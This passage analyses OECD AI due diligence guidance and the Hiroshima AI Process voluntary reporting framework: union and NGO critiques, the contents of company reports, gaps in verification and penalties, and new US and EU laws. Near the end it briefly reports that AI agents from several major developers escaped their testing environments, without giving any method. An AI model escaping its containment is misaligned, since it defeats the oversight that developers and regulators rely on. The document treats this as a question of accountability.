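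The National Contact Point can offer mediation, must issue a final statement when it closes the case, and may make recommendations. It could use the AI guidance to judge what the developer should have done. The procedure is "consensual and non-adversarial", in the OECD's words, so it cannot lead to a fine or an injunction. The union could still get a public account of the dispute and perhaps a settlement, which is more than the Principles alone would give it.

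OECD Watch campaigned for new duties on technology when governments revised the guidelines in 2023, then spent two years with unions and other groups pressing for the strongest possible AI guidance. It wanted the guidance to list AI's harms to human rights, workers, the environment, competition and society, with worked examples. It also criticises the OECD for leaving out governments as users of AI, including repressive ones that misuse it, and for not explaining where other AI standards fall short on remedy and on consulting those affected. But it values that the guidance covers suppliers, financiers and users as well as developers, and that it emphasises involving affected people at every step. It recommends that campaigners cite the guidance in complaints.

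The unions were harsher. In *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*, TUAC describes the guidance as "little more than a collection of broadly available information". It had expected concrete actions on particular risks, which would have helped unions check a company's conduct against the standard. It also regrets that the OECD left out collective bargaining and the International Labour Organization's declaration on fundamental rights at work.

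TUAC exaggerates when it complains that the OECD limits the involvement of workers and others to information and consultation. The OECD also suggests involving them in product design and testing, says that their active part in identifying harms is particularly important "where appropriate", and tells companies to respect the right to join a union. But it does not call for the shared decisions on reducing harm that TUAC wanted.

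Writing for the Manushya Foundation, a Southeast Asian rights group, Linis-Dinco (2026) objects in *Manushya's Statement on the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* to treating human rights violations as business risks. Linis-Dinco takes the promise that responsible AI brings "competitive advantage" as a sign of whose interests the OECD had in mind. The statement also criticises the OECD for ignoring people who label data for $1 to $3 an hour and for excluding the mining of minerals for chips. The criticism about data labelling is too strong, since the OECD lists data annotation among the activities the guidance covers and acknowledges harmful labour practices in such work. The guidance does exclude mining and hardware manufacturing, for which the OECD refers companies to separate guidance.

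The OECD said it left out a full account of the harms because a "risk-agnostic approach" would keep the guidance "evergreen". New risks do keep appearing, and companies already face many overlapping lists, but the OECD could have described well-documented harms and left the list open. It evidently could name risks, since it included a box of high-risk uses taken from other organisations' frameworks. An online tool meant to help companies understand the risks was due in mid-2026, according to *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, a notice from Australia's National Contact Point (AusNCP).

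Business influence could explain both the sales pitch and the missing list, because a company has less to fear from a complaint when the standard doesn't name its particular failing. But neither TUAC nor OECD Watch points to a draft passage that was removed at business's request. Government reluctance is at least as good an explanation for the silence on repressive states, since government delegates had to approve every word. The result looks most like an ordinary compromise. Campaigners and unions got coverage of a wide range of companies, a step on remedy and a link to an existing complaints route, but lost the detail that would have made complaints easier to win. The compromise favoured business, but that is far from enough to show capture.

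## Can voluntary reporting hold frontier developers to account?

Holding a company to account requires a standard for its conduct, information about what it has done, an independent check of that information, and a consequence if the company falls short. Financial reporting has all four. A listed company prepares its accounts under published rules, an outside auditor examines them, and a court can punish directors who falsify them.

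When the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework in May 2026, it said that participants provide "comparable information" on their practices and that this fosters "trust and accountability". The OECD also warns, on the page where it publishes the reports, that it does not certify anyone's compliance with the Hiroshima Code of Conduct. Whether the framework fosters accountability therefore depends on how many of the four parts it supplies.

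### Companies define the risks themselves

In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, the G7 countries pledged to monitor how organisations applied the code. The OECD wrote its questionnaire for this purpose and tested it that summer. The first version had 39 questions under seven themes: identifying risks, managing them and keeping systems secure, publishing information about systems, internal governance and incidents, labelling AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society.

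Companies report against a code of conduct, much of which is as general as the Principles. The first question in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* was how an organisation defines or classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks". The OECD left each company to say where the threshold for unreasonable risk lies.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) says that it scores its models by capability. A model that scores "High" needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks before release, and one that scores "Critical" needs them before OpenAI develops it further. This gives outsiders more to hold OpenAI to than the code does. But OpenAI wrote the standard and decides when a model has reached each level. A rival with a much laxer definition could have answered the question just as fully.

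### What the reports contain

The OECD publishes each report in full under the name of the organisation that submitted it. In the first year it set no length limit and no format for most answers, and companies' reports varied widely. *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, lists Anthropic's report at 10 pages, OpenAI's at 30 and Microsoft's at 60.

OpenAI mostly answered in prose. It reported, for example, that more than 100 outside testers, speaking 45 languages between them, had tried to provoke unwanted behaviour in GPT-4o before its launch. Readers can check these figures on the testing effort, but the answer does not include the number of serious faults the testers found or how many OpenAI fixed.

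Most answers in Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) consist of the words "Please see" and the name of a section on the company's own website. These include its answers on how it defines risks, tests models and protects unreleased model weights. An advantage of this practice is that the company can keep its site up to date, and its *Voluntary Commitments* page also shows which of its pledges each practice relates to. But Anthropic can edit that page at any time, so someone who follows the links later may not find what it told the OECD in April 2025.

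The fullest study of the first round came from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, reviewed the 24 reports available by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed, used or watched the framework. They found the reports' answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Most organisations did not clearly separate current practices from planned ones, and they rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would show whether a safeguard worked.

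The reports were also hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on its models. Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the questions, many of which asked whether an organisation did something without asking for details. They also noticed that some companies under heavy public scrutiny, with plenty of staff to write answers, gave less detail than smaller ones and relied on their existing documents instead.

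Brookings discloses that it receives unrestricted donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all filed reports, and states that donations did not influence the findings. Joshua Meltzer, one of the study's ten authors, had moved to a policy job at Amazon Web Services by the time it came out. Another, Karen Kornbluh, is a former US ambassador to the OECD. These ties are a reason to be careful with the study's praise for the framework as "a significant advancement", but less of a reason to doubt its criticism of large developers' answers, which does not favour the donors. The survey is the weakest part of the evidence, because the researchers recruited people through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels.

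The OECD read the same material more favourably. Its analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covered the first 20 reports, and in announcing it the OECD (2025) wrote that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The reports support only the claim that leading developers say they are taking such steps.

### Who reports, and who may

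The OECD lists 25 reports from 2025, 31 submitted between June and September 2026, and four from November 2026. Most of the companies with the strongest American models are on the list. Each year also has one American entry with no name. The 2025 entry must be Google's, because Bogen and colleagues include Google among that year's reporters and every other organisation has a named row. The 2026 entry is probably Google's too.

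| Developer | 2025 report | 2026 report, by late November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Probably |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No, despite a pledge |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | No, despite a pledge |
| Meta | No | No |
| xAI | No | No |
| Any Chinese developer | No | No |

When version 2.0 launched, the OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to report. Only about 20 of them had done so by late November. The rest may still keep their pledges, since the OECD accepts reports at any time and will use those it receives by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis. Anthropic, which was not on the list, also reported.

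*Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) lists Meta and Mistral AI among the 17 organisations that helped to develop the framework. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 had filed a report in the first round. The figure is a little unfair, because the 17 included a French testing laboratory and SaferAI, a non-profit group that assesses developers, neither of which is an obvious candidate for reporting. That does not excuse Meta and Mistral AI, which develop AI models themselves and did not file a report.

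Chinese developers, on the other hand, could not report in the first round. The OECD accepted reports only from organisations based in an OECD member country, a GPAI member country or a jurisdiction that adheres to the Recommendation, and China is none of these. The same rule excluded organisations from 13 countries whose governments had joined the Hiroshima process's Friends Group, a set of 57 countries and one region that support its aims. Bogen and colleagues list the 13 as Brunei, Bulgaria, Cambodia, Croatia, Cyprus, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. They add that companies in the three EU countries might have qualified through the EU's own adherence.

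Version 2.0 has attracted more reports from organisations that buy and use AI. The 31 reports from the summer of 2026 include nine from France, one of them from RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport. A Korean preparatory school has now reported twice. Reports like these may help similar organisations, but they don't make up for the absence of reports from Meta and xAI.

### Nobody checks the answers

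According to its notice to readers, the OECD "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" what organisations submit before it publishes the reports. The rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describe what its staff do check:

- that the organisation is based in an eligible jurisdiction
- that it has answered every question
- that its links and other supporting materials are accessible

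OECD staff do not assess the substance of a report, so an answer consisting only of a working link would pass. The reporting organisation must, however, attest that its report is accurate to the best of its knowledge, and the OECD may privately ask it for further information.

The only penalty in these rules is delisting. Organisations that commit to the code and complete the questionnaire appear on a web page with their names and logos, and the OECD may remove any that file late, ignore a request for more information, give inaccurate answers or act inconsistently with their reports. The last two grounds could matter a good deal, but OECD staff don't verify reports, so evidence of a breach would probably have to come from a journalist, a rival or an employee.

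Late filing is easier to detect. Nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025, including Amazon and SoftBank, had not reported again by late November 2026, although each had passed the twelve-month limit. Under the rules, the OECD may delist them but does not have to.

Outsiders can do some of the checking. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises that the companies had made to the Biden administration in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, while the average was only a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. The researchers used only public information, so a zero could mean that a company had poor security or that it had published nothing about it. The OECD has an advantage here because its questionnaire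 asks each company directly about model weights, but it loses much of that advantage when it accepts a link or a general assurance as the answer.

Companies have resisted being scored on their OECD reports. Ema and colleagues interviewed staff at 11 of the first 19 reporting organisations, seven of them Japanese and four American, and mostly spoke to the people who had drafted the reports. When the researchers showed a sample ranking at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, some participants objected strongly. Ema and colleagues largely agreed with them, arguing that reports should earn "credit for transparency efforts", that companies would start writing their reports to score well, and that audits might be better handled elsewhere.

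Companies that report have an obvious interest in avoiding a ranking, but their objection is not only self-interest, because a ranking could discourage reporting. Only companies that file can be ranked on their reports, so a low-scoring company could escape by dropping out, and one that never filed would lose nothing. Giving zero to every large developer without a report would remove that incentive, but it would also bring voluntary reporting closer to an obligation, which is presumably what some of the companies fear.

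### What the framework does well

The best evidence in the framework's favour is that many of the people Ema and colleagues interviewed said preparing a report had brought departments together and made them look at their own practices. Several Japanese companies found this co-ordination difficult, which suggests that it was real work. Others had mainly rearranged information that was already public. This does not hold a company to account, but a developer that has worked out who is responsible for handling incidents is better placed to deal with them.

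A common questionnaire might also give companies a shared vocabulary. So far it has only partly done so. Ema and colleagues found that reporting organizations used even "safety" and "transparency" in different senses.

Salesforce, an American software company, makes a commercial case for the framework in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, a post on the OECD's website. But openness can help a company win customers only if they can tell a careful developer from a careless one. Bogen and colleagues point out that companies gain less from good practices when outsiders cannot easily see the difference, and may oppose better comparison if it would expose their own gaps. A company that wants this advantage can't consistently object to every form of comparison.

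The OECD responded to several of these complaints in version 2.0. The new version distinguishes model developers from companies that build applications or only use AI, so each can focus on the questions relevant to it. Several questions combine tick-box answers with written descriptions, which the OECD says makes practices easier to compare.

It also includes questions about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 26 of the 31 organisations that reported in the summer of 2026 build or use agents. Twenty of the 26 described specific ways of identifying the risks, and eight assessed the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach, rather than the model alone. These counts are more useful than the general remarks the first round produced, because they show that six organisations with agents reported no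 specific way of identifying the risks, and readers can ask them why.

The new questions clearly improve the information companies report. They may also make the standard slightly more precise, since companies can see from the checkboxes which practices the OECD expects. Verification and consequences are as weak as before, because a company can make an unsupported claim by ticking a box as easily as by writing a paragraph.

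### What the law now requires

Some places also legally require frontier developers to report. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and risk a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*).

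A similar law in Illinois also takes effect at the start of 2027. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, which don't start until 2028. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, 2026).

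These laws add checks and penalties that the OECD's framework lacks. Illinois will have auditors, the European Commission can examine a model itself, and New York and the EU can impose fines, which the OECD cannot. Incident-reporting deadlines also mean that an authority should learn of a serious failure within days, while an OECD report may be a year old. The laws do less to set the standard that developers must meet, because the American ones rely heavily on safety frameworks that the developers write themselves.

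The OECD's framework is still useful alongside them. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organisation, compared version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice. It found that 80 per cent of the OECD's questions touch on EU requirements and that 58 per cent of those, or just under half of all the questions, align strongly or partly. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, which reports the comparison, notes that a company can reuse evidence it has prepared for the EU. It also stresses that OECD reports are public, so a customer in Japan or a researcher in Canada can read them.

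Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, noted that companies in the first round emphasised EU legislation as a basis for how they govern AI. Part of what they reported to the OECD as voluntary practice may therefore have been preparation for that legislation.

### A test of the framework

The OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* notes that AI agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have recently escaped their testing environments. If the reporting framework held developers to account, they would have to explain such failures in their reports.

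A developer has no clear duty to disclose incidents in its reports to the OECD. In 2025 the OECD asked organisations how they address incidents and whether they share information about them, but not which incidents had occurred. A developer could have answered all 39 questions accurately without mentioning an incident. The newer questions on agents cover risks and controls, and a company can describe its controls without reporting any failures.

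The yearly timetable is also a problem. OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July 2026, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 Update* (2026). Meta has no report to update, while the OECD lists OpenAI's latest report under the third quarter of that year and Anthropic's under the second. Anthropic's next regular report might therefore not be due until mid-2027.

The OECD can act before the next yearly report, because its rules allow it to request an extra one and to delist a company that doesn't reply in time. It could ask Anthropic and OpenAI what happened, what they had told the OECD about their controls, and what they have changed since. The European Commission has stronger powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The outcome is uncertain, since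 some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers tests of this kind.
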